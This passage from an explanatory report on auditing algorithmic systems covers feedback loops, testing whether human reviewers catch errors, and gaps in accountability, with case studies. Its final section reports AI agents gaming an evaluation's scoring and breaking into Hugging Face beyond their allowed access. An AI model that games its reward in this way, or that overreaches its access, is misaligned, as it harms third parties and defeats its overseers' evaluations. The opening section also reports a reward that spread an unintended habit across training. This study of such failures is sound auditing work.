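(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.68 ÷ 0.3415 ≈ 78

The 78-fold difference helped the investigators decide where to look, but it does not measure the effect of the reward, because the Nerdy instructions already included a request for playful language. OpenAI tested the reward by comparing its scores for answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. Answers with creature words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

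During training, mentions of the creatures also rose in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the words more common, some of the resulting answers became examples for fine-tuning (further training on chosen answers), and the model then used the words even more. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

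OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its programming agent.

OpenAI has not reported training the same model with and without the reused answers, so outsiders can't tell how much those answers contributed to the habit's spread. Rewarding a habit in one setting can spread it to others even if no answers are reused. Mentions of goblins were easy to count, but a slight tendency to sound too certain could spread the same way, and a search for odd words would not find it.

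### How large these loops are

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. It studies a campaign that backfired, run as a randomised experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost ended for each user once one such video had appeared, so it directly changed at most one video in a feed of about 400 a day.

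Late-night use rose by 14.75% that week compared with the control group, and was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week afterwards. Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender, which learned from how people responded to the celebrities and then changed what it showed them. The mix of videos in people's feeds did change, and the change lasted. But the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.58% in the later weeks, while the share of games videos rose by 3.89%, which is surprising if the recommender had mainly learned that people like celebrities. The platform randomised which users got the boost, but not whether the recommender learned from their responses, so some of the lasting effect may come from people getting used to staying up late. To separate the two explanations, the platform could have stopped its recommender from learning from that week's data for half of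 the treated users.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, provide further evidence that a system's outputs change people. They randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. The experiment measures only half of the feedback loop, because it was not designed to show how people whose opinions have changed then alter the ranking.

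Some feedback loops exist but are weak. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* finds that sellers and buyers respond to the house values published by the property site Zillow, and that Zillow quickly updates its values after a listing or sale. In simulations, however, disturbances soon faded. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that the strength of feedback is usually unknown, proposes a way to estimate it, and finds it fairly mild in two practical test cases.

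The recent evidence on policing still comes from simulation. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore and found predictive software less biased and more accurate than the older method of sending officers to past hotspots, but the software's bias grew faster. In some versions the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so an auditor should not assume which neighbourhoods a feedback loop will send extra patrols to. They also describe an earlier randomised trial in which the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. That trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, which is the theoretical concern.

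### Checks that can reveal a loop

The most direct check is random exploration, in which the organisation makes a few decisions by chance. If the police in the two-district example chose the district by coin toss on 10% of days, South would get about 50 patrols in 1,000 days and North 950. North would still record more new crimes, 950 to 50, so the auditor should always ask for the number of crimes per patrol, which would be one in both districts.

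The city could pick 25 of its 500 weekly reviews at random from all claims. That would give 1,300 random reviews a year, enough to estimate the share of claims that break the rules to within about 0.8 percentage points if the true share is 2%. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something similar with a model used to detect fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. Caseworkers should not know which claims came from the random sample, because they may search harder when they think the software has flagged a claim.

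Where predictions change outcomes, the organisation needs a group of people whose treatment the system does not influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping such a group and using its records to update a medical risk score. This would also show whether sepsis alerts inflate recorded sepsis. An ordinary A/B test may not be enough, because feedback in the live system can distort the result (*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, 2025). If 90% of users have the old version and both versions learn from everybody's clicks, the new one learns mostly from clicks on what the old one chose. Each version should therefore learn only from its own users.

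Those checks require some idea of where the loop might be. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, offer one that does not. The software adds a small random number to each prediction before anyone uses it, and engineers see whether later predictions follow the noise:

strength of the loop = change in the next prediction ÷ noise added to this one

The noise can affect the next prediction only through feedback, so any relationship between the two must be feedback. If scores typically vary by 20 points and the noise by 2, 10,000 claims are enough to estimate the feedback's strength to within about 0.2. The method recovered loops that the team had simulated in a search engine's historical data, which is weaker evidence than finding a real one. The method also keeps the model fixed, so it would miss a loop that works through retraining.

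Developers should tag every model-written training example with the model that produced it, the instructions that model had and the reward that selected the example. These tags extend the provenance records that an auditor already needs. Staff can then compare model-written examples with human ones, and train a small model with and without the model-written examples. Filtering by word is a poor substitute because it finds only habits that somebody has already noticed. It can also remove good data. For example, OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

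The last check is to compare the system's records with a source that the system cannot influence. Ensign and colleagues describe how Lum and Isaac did this for drug policing in Oakland, using survey estimates of drug use. The survey suggested that drug use was widespread across the city, while police records were concentrated in a few areas. Surveys have their own errors, and often too few respondents to estimate drug use in a single neighbourhood, but patrols don't cause those errors.

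### Who pays for the checks

These checks can harm people who did not choose to take part. A random fraud review may frighten an honest claimant, a patient in the unexposed group may miss a useful warning, and a random patrol may lead to stops that would not otherwise have happened.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the size of the unexposed group as a trade-off:

total harm = people held out × harm to each + everyone else × harm to each

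A larger group adds people to the first term, but its extra data improves the score for everybody in the second. The best size minimises the total. This is a sensible way to avoid holding out more people than necessary, but it does not justify the harm to any particular patient. If good evidence already shows that a score saves lives, a hospital should not withhold it to get cleaner data. It could instead compare wards that adopt an update at different times, in random order. If nobody knows whether the score helps, as with many that hospitals already use, the people held out may lose nothing.

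Careful test design can reduce the other harms. The city can keep paying claimants during random reviews, so that H1, the hazard of an eligible household going without rent money, does not arise. In policing, a survey of victims should come before random patrols. Semsar and colleagues note that police presence may reassure people in one neighbourhood and frighten them in another, so even patrols divided equally by coin toss would not burden both neighbourhoods equally.

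## Testing whether human review catches the system's errors

Many organisations have a person check a system's outputs before anyone acts on them, and they count this check as a safeguard. In the city's benefits office, caseworkers review every claim the tool flags. An auditor should test this review like any other component, by measuring how many errors the caseworkers correct and how many they add.

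### When review adds errors

Suppose a share e of a system's outputs are wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of those errors, but they also wrongly overturn a share f of the outputs that were right. Then:

share of errors after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

If the system errs in 5% of cases (e), it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers who correct 40% of those errors (d) fix 20 and leave 30. If they also overturn 3% of the 950 correct outputs (f), they add 28.5 errors on average, so review raises the total from 50 to 58.5.

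Whether these reviewers help depends on how bad the system is:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors before review, per 1,000 cases | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 35.7 |
| 5% | 50 | 58.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 87 |
| 20% | 200 | 144 |

These reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when about 7% of outputs are wrong. A team that improves its model should therefore test its reviewers again, because people who used to reduce errors may now add them. Reviewers may also become less careful as the model improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better of two AI tools.

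Review is more likely to help when people check only alerts, because so many alerts are false. In the Boston sepsis study, 85% of the stays with an alert did not involve sepsis, so even a careless reviewer would remove more errors than they added. But when a reviewer dismisses a correct alert, a patient's sepsis goes untreated. The formula counts every error equally, so an auditor should also weigh false alerts and wrongly dismissed alerts by the harm they do.

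The formula covers only the cases that reviewers see, so the city still needs its random reviews to find errors among the claims that the tool did not flag.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The best-studied cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on bad advice or miss problems the system did not flag.

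*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, so these results may not carry over to hospitals, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection.

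Reviewers may also lack time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, finds earlier evidence inconclusive on whether time pressure increases automation bias. But too little time can also prevent a check altogether, for example if a caseworker has four minutes for a claim and needs ten to reach the employer.

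Even an unhurried reviewer can't catch an error without the right information. If the pay-data company has switched to weekly totals and the caseworker's screen shows the same £369 that the tool used, the caseworker will probably accept the tool's result. The claimant's payslip would reveal the mistake.

Finally, some reviewers notice an error but can't act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers need the authority to overrule a system without damaging their careers. Legara and colleagues add that they need somewhere to refer difficult cases, and that without these conditions review exists in name only. The authority to overrule the system in a single case is separate from the authority to stop the whole system.

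### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that they received no information about why an application had scored highly.

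An official in that position knows that something may be wrong but not what to check. The applicant's file will often lack a signature or show an unpaid bill, which is easy to take as confirmation of the suspicion. The consequences were severe because the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole allowance even for a small fault. Tens of thousands of families suffered, many with debts they could not pay, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

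Better reviewers would not have prevented all of this. Investigators also stopped payments to groups of parents because they suspected their childcare agency, a decision that did not require a model. An official who recognised an honest mistake still had to apply the repayment rule. An auditor who tested only whether officials could spot the model's errors would have missed that rule, which caused much of the harm.

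### What recent trials found

In several trials from 2025 and 2026, researchers planted errors in AI advice and counted how many the reviewers caught. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one of these, in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

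Training reviewers does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Across all six cases, these doctors were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors given error-free advice. If the errors did not affect their other diagnoses, their accuracy on the three cases with faulty advice was about 29 percentage points lower. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial measures the harm from wrong advice, but it can't show whether doctors do better or worse with this tool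 than without it, because no group worked without AI.

A warning can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a similar trial with 72 doctors and advice from GPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The two cues were tested together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light would fail whenever all the models make the same mistake.

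In the largest trial, how often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no real difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones.

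Review has worked well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a small test described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never had. Five of the six doctors removed them, and the one who did not was the least experienced.

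A possible explanation for these results is that reviewers catch the errors they can easily check. A doctor can compare a note with their memory of the consultation, and anyone can compare a number with a table, but checking a diagnosis means working it out again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Even in notes, missing information is hard to catch because nothing on the page draws attention to it.

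### How to test the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors. In the city, the auditor can take old claims whose facts the city has since established, change the names, and put them in the caseworkers' queue as if the tool had just flagged them. Some of these flags should be wrong, to measure d, and some should be right, to measure f. The software must block any letter or payment that results. Staff should know that tests take place but not which claims are tests. Hospitals should use simulated patients or replay old cases, since a planted error in a live record could harm a patient.

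The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. Suppose 80% of a system's errors involve rules and 20% are swapped digits. At the catch rates that Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch 41% of the errors. An auditor who planted the opposite mix would measure a catch rate of 72% and overrate the same reviewers. Planting errors also should not change how often reviewers encounter them. In the two trials with doctors, half of the cases could contain an error, which may have made the participants more alert than they would be at work.

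About 100 planted errors are enough to measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, to within 10 percentage points. Measuring f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, takes roughly 1,100 correct outputs if f is about 3% and the estimate must be within one point. If the city plants ten wrong flags a week, it can measure d in ten weeks while adding only 2% to its 500 weekly reviews.

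Planted errors cover only the mistakes the auditor thought of, so the auditor also needs a blind second review of real cases. Another caseworker uses the original documents to decide a random sample of finished claims again, without seeing the tool's score or the first decision, and a third person settles disagreements. If the second reviewer saw the score, it could mislead both reviewers in the same way, and their agreement would look like accuracy.

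To separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes, the auditor can ask some reviewers to record a judgment before they see the system's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes counting the cases in which a reviewer changes a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. This count requires a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about which hiring decisions are fair, which makes it hard to show that a tool has unduly influenced anyone. In such cases the auditor can compare the reviewers' decisions with those of a panel and report how often the panel's members disagreed with each other.

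The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers overturn, can't show by itself that review works, though organisations often cite it as evidence. The reviewers in the first example overturn 48.5 outputs per 1,000, of which 20 were wrong. Reviewers with a d of 95% and an f of 0.1% would overturn almost the same number but leave 3.5 errors instead of 58.5.

Override rates are still useful for finding reviewers who behave unusually. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that the average share of words changed in AI-drafted notes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. Some of this variation reflected specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors typically changed much more than family doctors. An auditor should therefore compare reviewers who receive similar cases, preferably assigned at random, and compare each reviewer's busy weeks with quiet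 ones.

Time per case is usually a weak signal of how well a person reviewed it. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their answer was right or wrong. Only extreme times are informative. If reading the payslips takes four minutes, a caseworker who upholds a flag in 20 seconds has not read them.

The auditor should then check what happened after some of the overrides. In the city, this means checking whether the claimant received the payment, whether the tool flagged the same claim again the next night, and whether the caseworker had to justify releasing the money but not holding it. Extra work of this kind changes behaviour. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply the right figure for anything they rejected, participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, but in a benefits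 office the same shift would lead caseworkers to accept more of the tool's wrong flags.

Overrides should also reach somebody who can fix the cause. If caseworkers release 50 claims from the same employer's staff, an engineer should look at that employer's pay data. Gaube and colleagues provide a template that auditors can use to record who monitors what and who can intervene. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two people shared responsibility for the tool's oversight and that each might leave the oversight to the other.

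Managers can spoil these tests by punishing reviewers for missed errors, because they can most safely avoid punishment by overturning more outputs, which raises f. Managers should always report d and f together. The tests also need repeating, since reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back.

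### Whether oversight rules protect faulty tools

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Green argues that the evidence does not show that people can provide the oversight required, and that promising it legitimises faulty or disputed tools. An agency can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, without anyone having to show that the tool is good enough to use.

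The promise of human review also provides someone to blame when the system fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy work by investigators. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Critics say this happened to the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. An auditor can look for this by comparing what reviewers are held responsible for with the time, information and authority they have.

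One reply to Green is that the evidence against reviewers comes partly from unrealistic experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found none used experts doing work like their own. But many doctors in the newer trials still followed wrong advice on familiar kinds of work, so realism probably explains only part of the difference.

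A better reply is that review can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines those conditions and judges oversight by whether it reduces risk. The results with medical notes support this view. Green's proposal is compatible with it, because agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that their human oversight works, before the public approves the tool. Both sides could therefore accept a review process if its d and f have been measured, but an auditor should give no credit to an untested one. Green's second point still holds when reviewers do well, because correcting a tool's outputs doesn't make its purpose legitimate.

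### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AI's role in the strike is still unsettled.

In the fullest account, from Bloomberg, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, but its headline overstates it, because the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon had published nothing. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's targeting software, had recommended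 the site. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

Official findings could resolve some of this. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

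David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, the review may not have been capable of catching the error. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked at once, so we cannot tell from this rate how long anyone spent on the school.

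Investigators would need to find out how much time the reviewers had, how often they rejected Maven's recommendations that day, and whether they could see the age of the images or had any source that Maven had not used. If a reviewer approved the target despite newer evidence that it was a school, automation bias would be a likely cause. If the reviewer had only the old images that Maven had used, they could have approved the target even after a careful check, and the main fault would lie in the data.

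## Checking responsibilities, incentives and the path of warnings

A caseworker in the city's benefits office can release one claimant's payment but cannot change the tool's threshold, the number of staff or the contract with the pay-data company. If the same fault keeps recurring, someone with more authority has to fix it. That may not happen if everyone thinks fixing it is someone else's job, if the fix would hurt a manager's results, or if warnings never reach anyone who could act. An auditor can test for each of these causes.

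### Gaps between teams

In many organisations, one team builds the model and another builds the product around it. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. At several of these organisations, nobody had the job of testing the finished product. Model teams said their responsibility ended when they delivered a model that had passed an accuracy test. Product teams had no plan for testing the whole system and at most tried it out informally. Some established software companies left this testing to a quality department with no experience of testing machine learning.

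The teams also told each other too little. Model teams rarely received requirements for anything except accuracy and data security, and only two interviewees had received any about fairness. One project manager wanted to claim that a product would have no false positives, which the data scientist knew was impossible. Other teams sometimes changed a data source without warning the people whose model depended on it. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected telemetry, the automatic records of how a system performs in use. Model teams could not always see these records, so the people best able to recognise a failing model might learn of the failure late.

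Companies tend to divide their teams along the same lines as their software, so a fault in the connection between two components has no obvious owner. Many of the failures in earlier sections were of this kind, including the QRISK2 mapping error.

The interviews show how such gaps arise but not how common they are. The researchers spoke to few managers and no clients, and in several organisations to only one person. If staff don't know that anyone is in charge of testing, there is a gap even if their manager would say that someone is. The larger technology companies usually had clearer responsibilities, so an auditor should expect more of these gaps in small firms and in organisations new to machine learning.

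### Gaps between companies

Responsibility is harder to trace when a system's parts come from different companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, regulate or use AI. The map is most complete around the 36 model developers where the search began, and it leaves out private deals. A city that buys a finished tool would probably struggle to list everyone who contributed to it.

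For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers accepted that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that somebody elsewhere in the chain should prevent it. One who worked on general methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another, who built machine-translation demonstrations, expected the client who deployed the system to deal with any bias. Even engineers close to the final product left this work to others. A technical lead who sold virtual-reality software to the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the users.

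Most of these people were not making excuses. Software engineers divide programs into modules so they can work on one without understanding the others, and somebody who writes a general-purpose library can't foresee every use of it. But everybody in the chain can reason this way at once, including the firm at the end.

That firm may also lack the information it needs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers may keep a risk confidential or not know they have created it, and that some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers work together. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see along the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and treats accountability as impossible when responsibility is shared, within a firm or between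 firms. That seems too pessimistic, because a buyer can often use a contract to settle who is responsible.

An auditor can check the contract against four responses to harm that Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish. Suppose the pay-data company sends a wrong record and the city's tool holds an eligible person's payment:

| Response | Meaning | What the contract should settle |
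|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stopping the harm | Who can release the payment, including at weekends |
| Repair | Correcting what went wrong | How soon the company must correct the record |
| Reparation | Compensating the person | Who pays the claimant's charge for late rent |
| Prevention | Avoiding the harm in the first place | How much notice the company must give before it changes units |

If nobody has settled the third row, the claimant will probably pay the charge.

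### A named owner for each hazard

For each hazard listed in the mapping stage, the auditor should ask for the name of one person responsible for it. A list of component owners is not enough, because hazards often arise between components. The person responsible for a hazard needs access to evidence of it and the authority to act on that evidence.

The city's benefits manager is the natural owner of H1, the hazard that an eligible household goes without rent money, because the manager can change the threshold or pause the tool. But the manager's reports show only the number of reviews finished and the money recovered, so the manager could own H1 for years without learning how often it occurs.

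The manager also has a conflict of interest, because holding more payments may recover more money. *What's my role?* (2024), which presents a way to model responsibility for safety-critical AI, describes a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. The city could keep the manager in charge of stopping payments that break the rules, but make the head of claimant services the owner of H1, with the power to release all held payments at once.

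An organisation chart can name an owner whom nobody would think of calling, so the auditor should interview people at several levels separately and ask them all the same questions, such as who could switch the tool off tonight. If five people give three different names, the hazard has no owner in practice. The auditor should also interview contractors, because Widder and Nafus found that companies often gave them the ethics work that engineers did not want.

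People may not volunteer their doubts in an interview. Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. This lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. The auditor can run one premortem with the caseworkers and another with the managers, then check which reasons appear on only one list.

### Zillow Offers and the pressure to grow

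Whoever is responsible for a hazard may know about it and still have good reason not to fix it. In 2018 the property site Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. It closed the business in November 2021 and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow Group (2021) attributed the closure to the difficulty of forecasting house prices, quoting its chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that their unpredictability "far exceeds what we anticipated".

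Others blame the company's hurry to grow. Inman (2021) reported that anonymous employees described an effort called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with the rival firm Opendoor. Investors have also sued Zillow for misleading them. U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) summarises their complaint, which says that Zillow had a target of buying 5,000 houses a month. The evidence for the main claims varies in strength:

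| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Zillow cut the value of its unsold houses by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 | Company results |
| The division that bought and sold houses lost $881 million before tax in 2021 | Company results, as Zillow Group later reported |
| Zillow lacked the capacity to renovate and resell houses as fast as planned | Company results and the investors' complaint |
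| Zillow was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50–60% | One anonymous employee |
| Managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% | The investors' complaint |
| Zillow cut contractors' rates, so they took less work and unsold houses piled up | The investors' complaint |
| Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow credited better models and strong demand, not the raised offers | The investors' complaint |

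No court has decided whether the complaint is true. The 2024 order allowed the investors to sue as a group, and the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld it. In June 2026, Zillow asked the Supreme Court to review the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

BloombergQuint also concluded, from interviews with employees, competitors and business partners, that the fault lay in how Zillow used its tools and not in bad data or code. An auditor with access to the purchase records could test this by splitting the loss on each house, before costs, into two parts:

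price paid − resale price = (price paid − model's price) + (model's price − resale price)

Suppose the model priced a house at $400,000, managers raised the offer to $420,000 and the house sold for $390,000. Of the $30,000 loss, $20,000 came from the managers' increase and $10,000 from the model's error. Most of the total loss will come from the model's errors if Zillow's explanation is right, and much of it will come from the managers' increases if the investors are right about the raised offers.

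The two parts can also make each other worse. Owners know their houses' faults, so they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Raising every offer makes more of them too high, and the company ends up buying the houses that its model overvalued most. The employee who gave the 74% figure told Business Insider that "no one pumped the brakes". If that figure is right, it was itself a warning, because an unexpectedly high acceptance rate can mean that offers are too generous.

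The auditor should look for such pressures in the rules for bonuses and promotion and in the targets that managers repeat in meetings. The auditor can then apply those rules to a known failure. When the city's queue of held payments grew, the number of finished reviews rose from 400 to 500 a week. If the manager's bonus depended on finished reviews, the bonus would have gone up by 25% in the same weeks that claimants missed their rent. Adding a penalty for late payments would help, but people can game that measure too. It is safer if the pay of whoever owns H1 does not depend on how many claims the office processes.

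Pressure can also distort the evidence a company gives others. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, cut back safety work on a new subsystem for its 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. A series of fatal accidents followed.

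### How people get used to a warning

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Some engineers had warned repeatedly that launching in the cold was dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch and found what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a fault as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned each time, so the damage came to look like an acceptable risk.

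A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence than it feels. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been:

0.96²⁴ = 38%

Even a risk of 12% per flight would have produced 24 safe flights about 5% of the time.

People get used to a fault more easily when it harms someone else. Kroll and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin. Most are much less accurate on darker skin, but researchers had earlier judged the error acceptable, and the US regulator did not issue a formal alert until 2021. Black engineers did much of the work that exposed the problem.

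An organisation can also change its limits until the warning disappears. A test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, they responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

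Auditors can look for this by listing every limit that the organisation has loosened or broken, with the date and the reason. Suppose the city aims to pay eligible claimants within two days of missing a payment. It meets this limit 98% of the time in January and 90% in March. In April the manager extends the limit to five days, and the success rate returns to 98%. The auditor should recalculate April's figure with the two-day limit, which might show that the service was still getting worse.

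Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry is repeating six old mistakes. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they leave operators to take the blame. The paper is a useful list of what to look for, but its evidence comes from cases that ended badly. It does not count the many companies that rush their work and never have a disaster, so it can't show how much each habit raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues call for research on whether remedies such as better documentation make systems safer.

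### OpenAI's agents and the model it shelved

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was putting them through a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents' tasks were unsolvable, and their training had rewarded shortcuts that OpenAI had not intended. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

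Signs of trouble had appeared in May and June, but the work continued. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from those two months. Staff may not have known about all of the cases at the time.

Normalisation of deviance is one possible explanation. Staff who had often seen agents take harmless shortcuts could have come to regard them as ordinary. But the reports may also never have reached anyone with the authority to stop the work, or someone with that authority may have seen them and judged the risk small. These explanations call for different remedies, so an auditor would need to know who saw each signal, when, and what they decided. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". California alleges that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los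 Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court has yet to test that claim.

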